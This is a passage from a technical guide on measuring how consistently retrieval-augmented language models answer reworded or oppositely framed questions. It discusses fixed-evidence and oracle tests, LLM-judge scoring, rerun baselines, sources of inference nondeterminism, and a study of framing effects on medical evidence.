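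With the documents fixed, about 30% of Llama's answer pairs on MuSiQue disagreed with each other. Some of that disagreement may come from guessing, and some from reading the same evidence differently. The published averages combine the two. Of the four short-answer datasets, TriviaQA had the highest accuracy and the highest consistency, as expected if guessing caused much of the variation. However, Llama was less accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA, but more consistent. Difficult questions may also produce more misreadings, so comparing datasets can't show how much of the disagreement comes from guessing.

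To a user, it is a fault if the system guesses when the documents lack the answer, and also if its answer changes when they contain it. Guessing calls for better retrieval or a system that more readily reports that the answer is missing, while changing an answer that the documents support calls for a better generator. To tell the two faults apart, someone has to read the fixed documents for each test question and record whether they are sufficient to answer it. Searching automatically for the reference answer is not enough, because a passage can contain the right year in a sentence about something else, and a question that combines facts needs all of them.

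The tester can then sort the questions by whether the model answers them correctly under every wording, some wordings or none. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for document order when they prepared training data for their method. They divided the questions the model got wrong in every order by whether the documents contained the answer, and trained the model to reply "I don't know" when they did not. If the documents lack the answer but the model is still right under some wordings, it has probably drawn on what it learned in training or guessed correctly, so these questions should not count as successful grounding.

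For questions with sufficient documents, generator consistency comes closer to measuring how steadily the model uses its evidence. For questions without them, a more useful measure is how often the system responds to every wording by stating that the documents don't contain the answer. Averaging the two groups can make the generator look less steady than it is with good evidence, because guesses on the second group lower the average. The average can also mislead in the other direction, since a system that refused every question would score as perfectly consistent.

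### Tests with only correct documents

Another way to deal with insufficient evidence is to give the generator only documents known to be relevant and correct (the oracle setting). Perçin and colleagues compared this with the closed-book setting, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding. They tested the models on about 1,500 items each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and on 378 biomedical questions from BioASQ. In the oracle setting, they changed the question but kept the documents identical.

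The score was the share of answers that contained the reference answer, so it measured accuracy rather than agreement between answers. A fall of five points means the answers to at least 5% of the reworded questions went from right to wrong.

The researchers put typing errors into 10% or 25% of the words in each question. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had no documents, but mostly recovered when they had the correct ones, especially at the 10% level. This is probably because the documents contain the correct spelling of a name or term that the user has mistyped, whereas a model without documents has to recognise it from the misspelling alone.

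Ambiguity lowered accuracy in both settings and on all three datasets. This is unsurprising, because GPT-4o wrote these paraphrases under instructions to make each question "unclear to answer". Some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable replies to the vaguer question.

Redundancy had little effect on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but accuracy on BioASQ fell drastically, with or without documents. To create redundancy, GPT-4o was told to add related information to the question without giving away the answer. In a biomedical question, the added details may be technical and can lead the model to confuse the subject with a related gene or disease. They can also be wrong or change the question's meaning. These paraphrases scored lowest for similarity to the originals on an automatic measure of meaning, so an expert would need to read them to judge how much of the loss was due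 to the model rather than the paraphrasing.

A more formal tone sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, depending on the model and the dataset. Of the five changes, this one and the lower level of typing errors come closest to harmless rewording, and neither consistently lowered accuracy by much when the model had the right documents. Individual answers can still change while accuracy holds steady, as happened in the Capital One and Maryland tests.

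Even the oracle setting may not always have supplied enough evidence, because the researchers cut each document to 100 words. BioASQ draws on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and many are longer than that. With the original wording, Llama's answers contained the reference answer for 71% of BioASQ questions in the oracle setting. The other 29% may include cases where the cut removed the answer, as well as correct answers phrased differently from the reference. Testers who use oracle documents should check that the truncated text still contains the answer.

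### Finding out which component caused the change

When a complete system gives a worse answer to a reworded question, the retriever or the generator may be responsible. To find the cause, Perçin and colleagues compared how much each rewording changed the retriever's Recall@5, the generator's oracle score, and the end-to-end score. Recall@5 is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first five results.

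They then calculated the correlation between the change in each component and the end-to-end change. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. For Llama with BGE-Base, a retriever that compares numerical representations of meaning, the correlations were:

| Change in wording | BioASQ, retriever | BioASQ, generator | Natural Questions, retriever | Natural Questions, generator |
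|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Formal tone | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguity | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Typing errors, 10% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Typing errors, 25% | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

On Natural Questions, changes in end-to-end performance followed changes in the retriever's performance for every kind of rewording. On BioASQ, they followed the retriever's for typing errors and the generator's for the other kinds. With typing errors in 25% of the words, BGE-Base's Recall@5 on Natural Questions fell from 64.59% to 34.35%. With redundant wording on BioASQ, it fell only from 36.06% to 33.01%, but the complete system still lost a good deal of accuracy, which suggests the generator was responsible.

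The correlations are too low to identify what caused an individual failure. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even the highest correlation in the table, 0.40, corresponds to only 16%. The correlations are low partly because most answers stay right or stay wrong, which leaves little variation to explain. The retriever's score can also fall without making the answer worse, for example when the system loses one relevant document but keeps another that contains the answer.

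The pattern also depends on the retriever. When Perçin and colleagues replaced BGE-Base with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, the result for redundancy on BioASQ reversed. Llama's end-to-end changes now correlated more with the retriever (0.27) than with the generator (0.18). Extra words particularly hurt BM25, whose Recall@5 fell from 45.22% to 25.01%. The result reversed even though the generator stayed the same, so a team that replaces its retriever should repeat the analysis.

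Some studies, such as *Out of Style* and *How You Ask Matters!*, run every rewording through the whole system. Their end-to-end scores reflect what users will experience, but they can't isolate the generator. When the documents change with the wording, a different answer may be a faithful reading of different evidence. Measuring the retriever separately helps, but it doesn't show what the generator would have answered if the documents had stayed the same. In the Natural Questions group with the least document overlap, for example, Llama's consistency was 41.5% end to end and 67.0% with fixed documents, so the end-to-end score alone would make the generator look very unstable.

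Closed-book studies have the opposite limitation, because they isolate the model but remove the documents. PromptSET, a dataset for studying how small changes in a prompt affect a model's answers, is closed-book. Its findings are a reason to test a grounded system, but they are not an estimate of that system's error rate. Perçin and colleagues found that typing errors did much more damage without documents than with them, so a closed-book test would overstate that problem. Ambiguity was harmful in both settings. The closed-book scores also did not predict which model would do best with documents. Mistral was the most accurate of the three generators in the oracle setting, although how much it could answer without documents varied by dataset.

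## Scoring agreement and allowing for run-to-run variation

A fixed-evidence test produces several answers to each question, and the tester must then decide which of them agree. Scoring understates the system's consistency if it treats "seven days" and "one week" as different answers, and overstates it if it treats "seven days" and "two days" as the same. Even with perfect scoring, some of the disagreement may not come from the wording, because a system can give different answers to the same question asked twice in identical words.

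### Ways to compare two answers

The simplest method is to check whether the two answers match exactly, usually after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. This suits multiple-choice questions. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a study of how consistently small models answer repeated questions, calls the comparison trivial in that case because each answer is a single letter. Exact match is too strict for free text because it treats "seven days" and "7 days" as different answers.

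Word overlap gives partial credit. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases two texts share. In its simplest form, BLEU-1, the score of one answer against another is

$$\text{BLEU-1} = p_1 \cdot \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the first answer's words that also occur in the second, $c$ is the length of the first answer and $r$ the length of the second. "Up to seven days" scores 0.75 against "Up to two days", because three of its four words match, and 0 against "One week at most". The pair that disagrees gets the higher score.

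BLEU also depends on which answer comes first. "Seven days" scores 0.08 against "Seven days, or two in exam weeks", because the formula penalises a first answer that is shorter than the second. In the reverse order, the score is 0.29. Averaging the two scores removes the dependence on order but doesn't fix the problem with the contradictory pair.

With longer answers, BLEU can make the less consistent of two systems look more consistent. On Natural Questions with fixed documents, Llama's answers had a BLEU agreement of 22.4, and the LLM judge rated 68.2% of pairs consistent. After the Capital One and Maryland researchers fine-tuned Llama on reference answers, BLEU agreement rose to 56.2, but judged consistency fell to 55.0% and judged accuracy dropped from 61% to 22%.

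Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words in context, so they can give "one week" and "seven days" a high similarity score. They may also give "two days" and "seven days" a high score, because both are lengths of time and occur in similar sentences. This is a serious weakness for questions about dates, doses or limits, where the answer is a single number.

An entailment model decides whether one statement follows from another. The answer "Seven days, or two in exam weeks" implies that a loan can last up to seven days, but "Up to seven days" does not imply the exam-week limit. A one-way check could therefore miss the omission, while a two-way check would catch it. With long answers, though, a two-way check counts every extra detail as a disagreement. Recording omissions and contradictions separately helps, since a user may tolerate omissions but not contradictions.

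### What an LLM judge has to be told

An LLM judge can in principle handle all these cases, but its verdict depends on what its prompt contains. For short answers, the Capital One and Maryland researchers gave the judge two "sentences" and asked whether they were consistent with each other. The prompt did not include the question or mention that there was one. The answers "2009" and "1963" conflict only if the judge knows that both are supposed to be the year *Doctor Who* was first shown in HDTV. A judge that took the instruction literally could therefore mark many conflicting answers as consistent and raise the consistency score. The paper describes no human check of the judge's verdicts, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

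The prompt for long answers was stricter. It specified that both answers were to the same question, though it didn't include that question either. The judge had to count answers as inconsistent if they addressed the question "in different ways", so two valid explanations that took different approaches would fail. Some of the difference between Llama's 88.5% on TriviaQA and its 68.2% on Natural Questions may therefore come from the instructions to the judge. A better prompt would include the question and specify which differences matter.

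In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM judge with people. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. Over six benchmarks, its agreement with the majority of three annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which has free-form questions about stories. The annotators agreed with each other about as much on that benchmark (0.69 on a similar measure), so the answers were probably hard for anyone to score.

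The judge is also a language model, so the wording of its prompt may affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing this. At the least, a tester should keep the judge's prompt and model version the same throughout.

Small error rates in the judge matter more as the system gets steadier. Let $p$ be the true share of pairs that agree, $a$ the share of disagreeing pairs that the judge wrongly passes, and $b$ the share of agreeing pairs that it wrongly rejects. The measured consistency is then

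$$m = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

If 95% of pairs truly agree and the judge is wrong on 5% of agreeing pairs and 5% of disagreeing pairs, measured agreement is 90.5%. Apparent disagreement nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. A tester can correct for this by having people label a sample of the pairs to estimate $a$, the share of disagreeing pairs the judge passes, and $b$, the share of agreeing pairs it rejects. True agreement is then $p = (m-a)/(1-a-b)$, where $m$ is measured agreement. The sample should include both passed and rejected pairs, since each group reveals a different kind of mistake.

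### From pairs to questions

A pairwise score is easy to misread as a share of questions. Five answers make ten pairs, and a single answer that differs from the other four breaks four of them. The possible splits are:

| How five answers divide | Pairs that agree, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| All the same | 10 |
| 4 and 1 | 6 |
| 3 and 2 | 4 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |
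| All different | 0 |

Suppose a system's consistency is 68%. It might give five identical answers to 68% of questions and five different answers to the other 32%. Or every question with any disagreement might have just one answer that differs from the other four, which gives that question a score of 0.6. If $x$ is the share of such questions, the average is $0.6x + (1-x)$, which equals 0.68 when $x$ is 80%. A score of 68% can therefore mean that anywhere from about 32% to about 80% of questions had some disagreement.

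The share of questions with inconsistent answers can vary for the same pairwise consistency score, and the possible range depends on the number of wordings. With three answers per question, one differing answer makes two of the three pairs disagree, so a score of 68% means that 32% to 48% of questions have inconsistent answers. Studies that use different numbers of wordings can therefore report the same consistency for systems that answer inconsistently on very different shares of questions.

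This arithmetic assumes that answers fall into separate groups of matching answers, but a judge may match A with B and B with C, yet not A with C. If a question can have just one mismatch among its ten pairs, 68% is compatible with every question having some disagreement.

The pairwise score estimates how often two people who ask the same question in different words would get the same answer. Readers who need answers to stay the same under every wording also need the share of questions on which all answers agreed.

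It is also possible to calculate how many changed answers a steady accuracy can hide. If a system is right on a share $a_1$ of questions in one wording and $a_2$ in another, the share of questions on which it changed between right and wrong can be anything from

$$|a_1 - a_2| \quad\text{to}\quad \min(a_1 + a_2,\; 2 - a_1 - a_2)$$

Llama's exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.0% for the original questions and 33.7% for paraphrases with the documents held fixed. Given those two figures, anywhere from 3.3% to 70.7% of the questions could have changed between right and wrong.

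### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from scoring errors. They tested seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid scoring method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options and ignored what it would actually write. If a template asks for "I have chosen option B", the bare option may be an unlikely reply, so the method can mark a model wrong even though it would have chosen correctly.

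On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When an LLM judge scored the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

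On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and its scores showed about as little sensitivity as the judge's. The problem was therefore poor rules, and rule-based scoring can work when the rules cover the forms a correct answer may take. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat had a standard deviation of 0.141 under rigid scoring and 0.018 under the judge, so the stability isn't limited to newer models. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge. But the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers was 0.005 with the GPT judge and 0.020 when Gemini judged itself, so the choice of judge could still affect apparent sensitivity.

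This is good evidence that average accuracy varied much less between templates than earlier work suggested. However, Hua and colleagues changed the templates and kept the questions the same. One NarrativeQA template was styled as a crime story and another as a game show, but both used the question's original wording. The results therefore don't show how the models respond when a user rewords the question.

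The study's human check also shows that many individual answers can change while the average stays nearly the same. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall. It was the same for 86% on ARC-Challenge, where the answers came from Gemma-2, the model whose standard deviation was only 0.005. The other seven of those 50 questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On NarrativeQA, which supplies a text and so comes closest to grounded generation, correctness was the same for 66% of questions.

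Those figures need some allowance for marking errors. With 12 answers per question, a 1% error rate would make the answers to about 11% of perfectly stable questions appear to change. But the annotators recorded only whether each answer was right, so their marks would not show a switch from one wrong answer to another. A judge removes much of the false disagreement that rigid scoring creates, but the remaining disagreement is not necessarily false. The Capital One and Maryland tests also used a judge, and many answers still differed.

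### The rerun baseline

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the system's ordinary variation between runs. To find out how much, the tester asks each wording several times and calculates

$$\text{wording effect} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}}$$

The rerun baseline, $A_{\text{same}}$, is the average agreement between repeated answers to one wording, and $A_{\text{different}}$ is the average agreement between answers to different wordings. If repeated answers agree 85% of the time and answers to different wordings agree 70%, the wording effect is the difference, 15 points. Without the baseline, a tester might attribute all 30 points of disagreement to wording.

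Both averages should come from the same questions, documents, decoding settings and scoring method. With five wordings and three runs of each, a question has 15 answers, which make 15 pairs with the same wording and 90 pairs with different wordings. The wordings are best run in a random, mixed order. If the tester finishes one wording before starting the next, a change in the service during the test will look like an effect of wording.

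Subtracting run-to-run disagreement partly cancels the judge's errors. If the judge rejects matching answers at rate $a$ and accepts differing answers at rate $b$, both for repeated runs and for different wordings, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $1 - a - b$. A true difference of 10 points would then appear as 9 when both rates are 5%. But the error rates may differ between the two groups, because repeated runs often produce identical text, which is easy to judge, while different wordings tend to produce differently phrased answers, which are harder to judge. People should still check a sample of the rejected pairs.

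The decoding method can greatly change the size of the effect. In the earlier invented example, one wording gives "Up" a probability of 0.50 as the first token and "Seven" 0.46, and another wording swaps the two. Under greedy decoding, two runs of the same wording always start with the same token, and two runs of different wordings never do, so the effect on the first token is 100 points. If the system samples in proportion to the probabilities, two runs of the same wording both start with "Up" or both start with "Seven" 46.2% of the time ($0.50^2 + 0.46^2$), and two runs of different wordings do so 46.0% of the time ($2 \times 0.50 \times 0.46$). The effect shrinks to about 0.2 points because a user is about as likely to get one answer as the other under either wording. A tester who wants to know what users will experience should therefore use the deployed system's decoding settings.

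### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Even with greedy decoding, the rerun baseline can fall below 100%. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether a server processes it alone or together with other requests, although evaluations and LLM judges commonly assume that greedy decoding always gives the same output.

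The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A common explanation is that the many parallel cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and so add the numbers differently each time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, instead attributes the variation to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor produced the same result every time. But the order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Two identical requests can therefore go through slightly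 different arithmetic if the server is busier for one of them.

Such tiny differences change the text only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation in token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible variation near 0 or 1. Rounding is unlikely to matter if a document states the answer plainly and the model gives the right token a probability close to 1. It matters more when the leading tokens have similar probabilities, which is also when a change of wording is most likely to alter the answer.

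Longer answers have more chances for a near-tie. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a ten-token answer would change about 1% of the time and a thousand-token answer about 63% of the time. This probably helps explain a result in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The study ran a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on mathematics problems with greedy decoding. When the system used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of the outputs differed at some point between configurations. With the more precise 32-bit format, only 2.2% did.

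Switching between 16-bit formats can also change a model's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. A test in one format may therefore not reproduce the exact outputs of a deployed system that uses another. However, these percentages count any difference in the text, and many of the differing outputs may still have given the same answer.

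Prefix caching is another source of variation, and it is especially relevant to fixed-evidence tests. When several requests begin with the same text, many servers save the calculations for that text and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with greedy decoding and one request at a time, so that batching could not interfere. Repeated runs matched in every token and reported probability with caching off, but with caching on, reusing the saved calculations often led to a different output from computing them again. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, this happened in 37.4% of test episodes with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits.

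Each episode in that study was a long task with about ten requests, and one changed token could affect everything after it, so a single answer should differ less often than a whole episode. In a further test on single mathematics questions, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

In a typical fixed-evidence test, the template and documents come before the question, so every prompt starts with the same long text. The server may process that text for the first prompt and reuse the saved calculations for the others. If the original question always goes first, only its prompt is calculated entirely from scratch, and a difference caused by caching can look like an effect of wording. The tester can turn caching off or randomise the order of the wordings. Checking the server's records to confirm that caching is off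 is worthwhile, because the researchers found that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the saved calculations in place.

Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. Someone testing a commercial service usually can't control this, but they can measure the variation by running each wording several times.

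### Random sampling without reruns

Many deployed systems deliberately sample tokens at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. The system divides the model's score for each token by the temperature $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities ($p_i \propto e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is the score). Temperatures close to 0 approach greedy decoding, and high temperatures make unlikely tokens more common.

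The Capital One and Maryland researchers tested Qwen-2.5-3B on ELI5 at four temperatures. The table shows judged accuracy on the original questions and agreement between answers to paraphrased questions when the documents stayed the same.

| Temperature | Judged accuracy (%) | BLEU agreement | Judged consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0 | 14.4 | 62.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.0 | 15.2 | 65.3 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 5.2 | 59.5 |
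| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Oddly, some randomness appears to make the answers more consistent. If this test also used about 100 questions, a three-point rise could easily be chance. The 14-point rise in accuracy is at the edge of what chance could produce between two samples of that size, so it would need to be repeated before anyone used it to set the temperature. Accuracy clearly collapsed at a temperature of 2.0, where none of the answers were correct.

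The table has no rerun baseline, so it can't show how much of the disagreement at a temperature of 1.0 came from wording. If two runs of one wording agreed 90% of the time, the 59.5% agreement in the table would mean that wording accounted for about 30 points, but if they agreed only 60% of the time, wording would account for almost nothing. The problem is smaller at temperature 0, where run-to-run variation comes only from the numerical causes above.

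### A test with rerun controls

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) measured a rerun baseline in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend products and compared the lists of recommended brands by Jaccard overlap.

When the researchers repeated 50 prompts 30 times each within a day, the average overlap between runs was 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For what they call cosmetic rewording, such as "best CRM" against "top CRM" (CRM is software for managing customer relationships), the overlap was 0.288. If the lists are of equal length, two wordings shared about 45% of their brands, while repeated runs shared 67% to 76%. Rewording a prompt changed the list about as much as asking a different company's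 model, which gave an overlap of 0.33. Raising the reasoning effort changed the overlap across wordings by at most 0.05 in either direction.

The gap of 0.21 to 0.32 is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but it doesn't measure generator consistency, because each run searched the live web. Even with the same wording, repeated runs retrieved websites with an overlap of only 0.40 to 0.74.

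The subtraction also has a weakness, because the rerun baseline came from 50 prompts and the paraphrases from about 20 others. If the second set covered products with more competing brands, rerunning those prompts unchanged might also have produced less agreement. Some of the paraphrases were also not fully equivalent. "Compare top CRM tools" invites a longer list than "which CRM should I use", but the researchers counted both as cosmetic variations.

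Scoring also added some noise. Two LLM judges extracted the recommended brands from each answer, and their lists overlapped by only 0.65 to 0.67. Jack and colleagues counted a brand only if both judges listed it, which reduces false entries but loses some genuine ones. This noise would affect repeated runs as well as paraphrases, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

### Why uncertainty depends on the number of questions

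A test with 100 questions and five wordings yields ten pairs per question, or 1,000 in total. If the pairs were independent, a consistency of 68% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The margin of about 9 points given earlier for Llama's 68.2% treats each question as a single result, which would be right if a question's ten pairs always agreed or disagreed together.

Most tests fall somewhere between. With $m$ questions, $k$ pairs per question and an average correlation $\rho$ between pairs from the same question, the effective sample size is roughly

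$$\frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 100 questions, ten pairs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 182, which gives a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Adding wordings helps much less than adding questions, because new wordings of an ambiguous question will mostly repeat the same problem.

A tester doesn't need to know the correlation to calculate a confidence interval. The usual method is a clustered bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each chosen question together, and recalculates the average. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. Jack and colleagues did this with groups of related prompts and obtained an interval of 0.215 to 0.361 around their 0.288. The interval is wide because there were only about 20 base prompts, but its upper end is 0.14 below the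 lowest rerun average. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* reports no error bars.

To estimate the wording effect, the tester should first take the difference between each question's agreement across reruns and its agreement across paraphrases, then resample those differences. Some questions get unstable answers even when the wording stays the same, and subtracting within each question removes much of that variation from the comparison. This only works if the reruns and paraphrases cover the same questions. The spread of the differences determines how many questions the test needs. For instance, if their standard deviation is 30 points, it takes about 140 questions to measure the wording effect to within 5 points.

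## Questions that lean towards an answer

A patient who hopes a treatment will help may ask "Does it work?", while one who has heard bad things about it may ask "Does it not work?" These questions aren't paraphrases, because if the trials favour the treatment, the right answer is "yes" to the first and "no, it does work" to the second. But the conclusion about the treatment should be the same either way. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses the same logic to test language models on moral dilemmas. A proposal and its negation concern a single question, so it is clear which pairs of answers are coherent.

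Leading questions need a separate test, partly because their answers are harder to score. If one question asks whether a treatment works and another asks whether it fails, "yes" to one and "no" to the other can be consistent, while "yes" to both is a contradiction that a direct comparison would count as agreement. The tester therefore has to compare the conclusions. Asking for a full sentence also helps, because a bare "no" to "Does it not work?" is ambiguous. Mixing leading questions into an ordinary paraphrase set would also hide whether answers shift toward the one the question suggests, which matters if the system tends to tell people what they seem to expect.

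### Opposite questions about the same trials

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, ran this test on medical evidence. They started from Cochrane reviews, which bring together the clinical trials on a treatment, and used the abstracts of the trials that each review's experts had selected as the fixed documents. A small language model extracted the treatment and the condition from 368 reviews, with about five trials each. The researchers inserted these into 16 pairs of templates, 12 for single questions and four for the turns of a conversation. Four of the 12 single-question pairs, with X for the treatment and the condition omitted, were:

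| Topic | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How effective is X? | How ineffective is X? |
| Efficacy | Does X work? | Does X not work? |
| Safety | Is X safe? | Is X dangerous? |
| Second opinion | My doctor says X will work. Do you agree? | My doctor says X won't work. Do you agree? |

The eight models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Qwen3 and two of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model. They ran at default sampling settings and wrote answers of about 150 words with citations. The template put the question before the abstracts, and putting it after them might give a different result.

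An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each answer and classified its conclusion about the evidence. For a review of amantadine, a drug for fatigue in multiple sclerosis, the conclusion was about the share of patients who improved with the drug compared with a placebo, and the judge could choose "higher", "lower", "the same" or "uncertain". Two answers counted as agreeing if the judge chose the same option for both. As a baseline, the researchers asked the positive question twice.

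Agreement averaged 76.2% when the models answered the positive question twice and 72.0% when they answered opposite framings, and it fell for all eight models. Yun and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F$$

Here $A$ is the probability that two answers agree, and $F$ is 1 for opposite framings and 0 for a repeated question. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −0.219, so opposite framings multiplied the odds of agreement by $e^{-0.219}$, or about 0.80.

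The reported standard error of 0.015 is about what the formula gives if every pair is independent. But each review contributed 128 pairs to each condition (16 templates for each of eight models), so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Still, it would have to be more than seven times as large for chance to plausibly explain the gap.

The effect appeared with every type of question and was largest between "How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?" The researchers suggest that these questions require the model to weigh the evidence itself. The wording may also contribute, because "How ineffective is X?" implies that X is ineffective to some degree, while "Does X not work?" leaves open whether X works.

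### What the four-point gap contains

When a model was asked the same positive question twice, its judged conclusions differed for 23.8% of pairs, compared with 28.0% when the two questions had opposite framings. Repetition alone would therefore be expected to produce about 85% of the disagreement seen with opposite framings.

Some of this disagreement comes from random sampling, and some probably comes from unclear evidence. The amantadine trials reported small and inconsistent improvements, so a model could reasonably answer that the drug helps a little or that its effect is uncertain. The score counts "higher" against "uncertain" as a disagreement, just as it does "higher" against "lower". The 28.0% is therefore not a rate of contradictory advice, and the extra four points could come largely from more cautious answers.

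A few of the paired questions also differ in subject. An answer to "Is X dangerous?" will probably focus on side effects, but the judge still has to decide whether, say, fatigue improved. If the answer barely mentions fatigue, the judge may choose "uncertain", which looks like a framing effect even if the model read the trials the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was largest for the effectiveness questions, which are about benefit in both framings.

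The judge's mistakes are harder to assess. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly answered 66.7% of 216 questions from a related benchmark, where it had to draw conclusions from trial abstracts and choose among five options. Reading the conclusion of a single answer is easier, so its error rate here may be much lower, but the researchers did no systematic human check. Random mistakes would usually shrink the gap, but mistakes that occur more often with one framing could widen it, for example if the judge tended to misread "the trials do not show that X is ineffective".

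The rerun baseline is also limited because it repeated only the positive question. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an answer to the positive question gets verdict $k$, and let $n_k$ be the same probability for the negative question. Two answers to the positive question agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, and answers to opposite questions agree with probability $\sum p_k n_k$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the positive question leads to "higher" 90% of the time and "uncertain" 10%, while the negative question leads to them 80% and 20% of the time. Repeated answers to the positive question then agree 82% of the time and answers to opposite questions 74%, a gap of eight points. But repeated answers to the negative question agree only 68% of the time. Measured against the average of the two baselines, which is 75%, the gap is just one point. In general, this fairer gap is

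$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k n_k^2 - \sum_k p_k n_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - n_k)^2$$

Part of the published four points may therefore come from less steady answers to negative questions. The bias could also go the other way, if negative questions get steadier answers. A tester can settle this by repeating both framings and reporting how often each leads to each verdict. Those shares would also show which way the conclusions moved and by how much, which an agreement rate can't show.

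The effect barely showed in measures of textual similarity. Compared with asking the positive question twice, asking it with opposite framings lowered the similarity of the two answers' embeddings by at most 0.03 and the overlap between their citations by at most 0.04, on scales where 1 means identical. Two answers can cite the same trials but draw different conclusions from them, so matching citations are weak evidence of a matching conclusion.

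### Longer conversations and plainer language

The conversation templates applied more pressure. In the positive version, the user asked how effective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's good experience and many positive testimonials online. The user next asked, "This means I should get X, that's safe right?" and finally said, "I'll proceed with X as you recommended." The negative version ended with the user deciding to avoid the treatment "as you discouraged it".

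| Setting | Same framing twice (%) | Opposite framings (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | 3.0 |
| Conversations | 78.4 | 70.7 | 7.7 |

The gap was more than twice as large in conversations, and it generally grew from turn to turn, except with GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B. Only 1.7 points of the widening came from lower agreement between opposite framings. The other 3.0 points came from higher agreement between repeated positive conversations, perhaps because steady pressure in one direction makes the answers more alike.

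Other things besides persuasion also changed between turns. The third turn moved on to safety, and the fourth, which was not a question, credited the model with advice it may never have given. Each later turn also followed the model's own earlier answers, which could already differ between the two conversations even though the trial abstracts were the same. To measure how much the accumulated conversation contributes, a tester could send the last message on its own or insert the same earlier answers into both versions.

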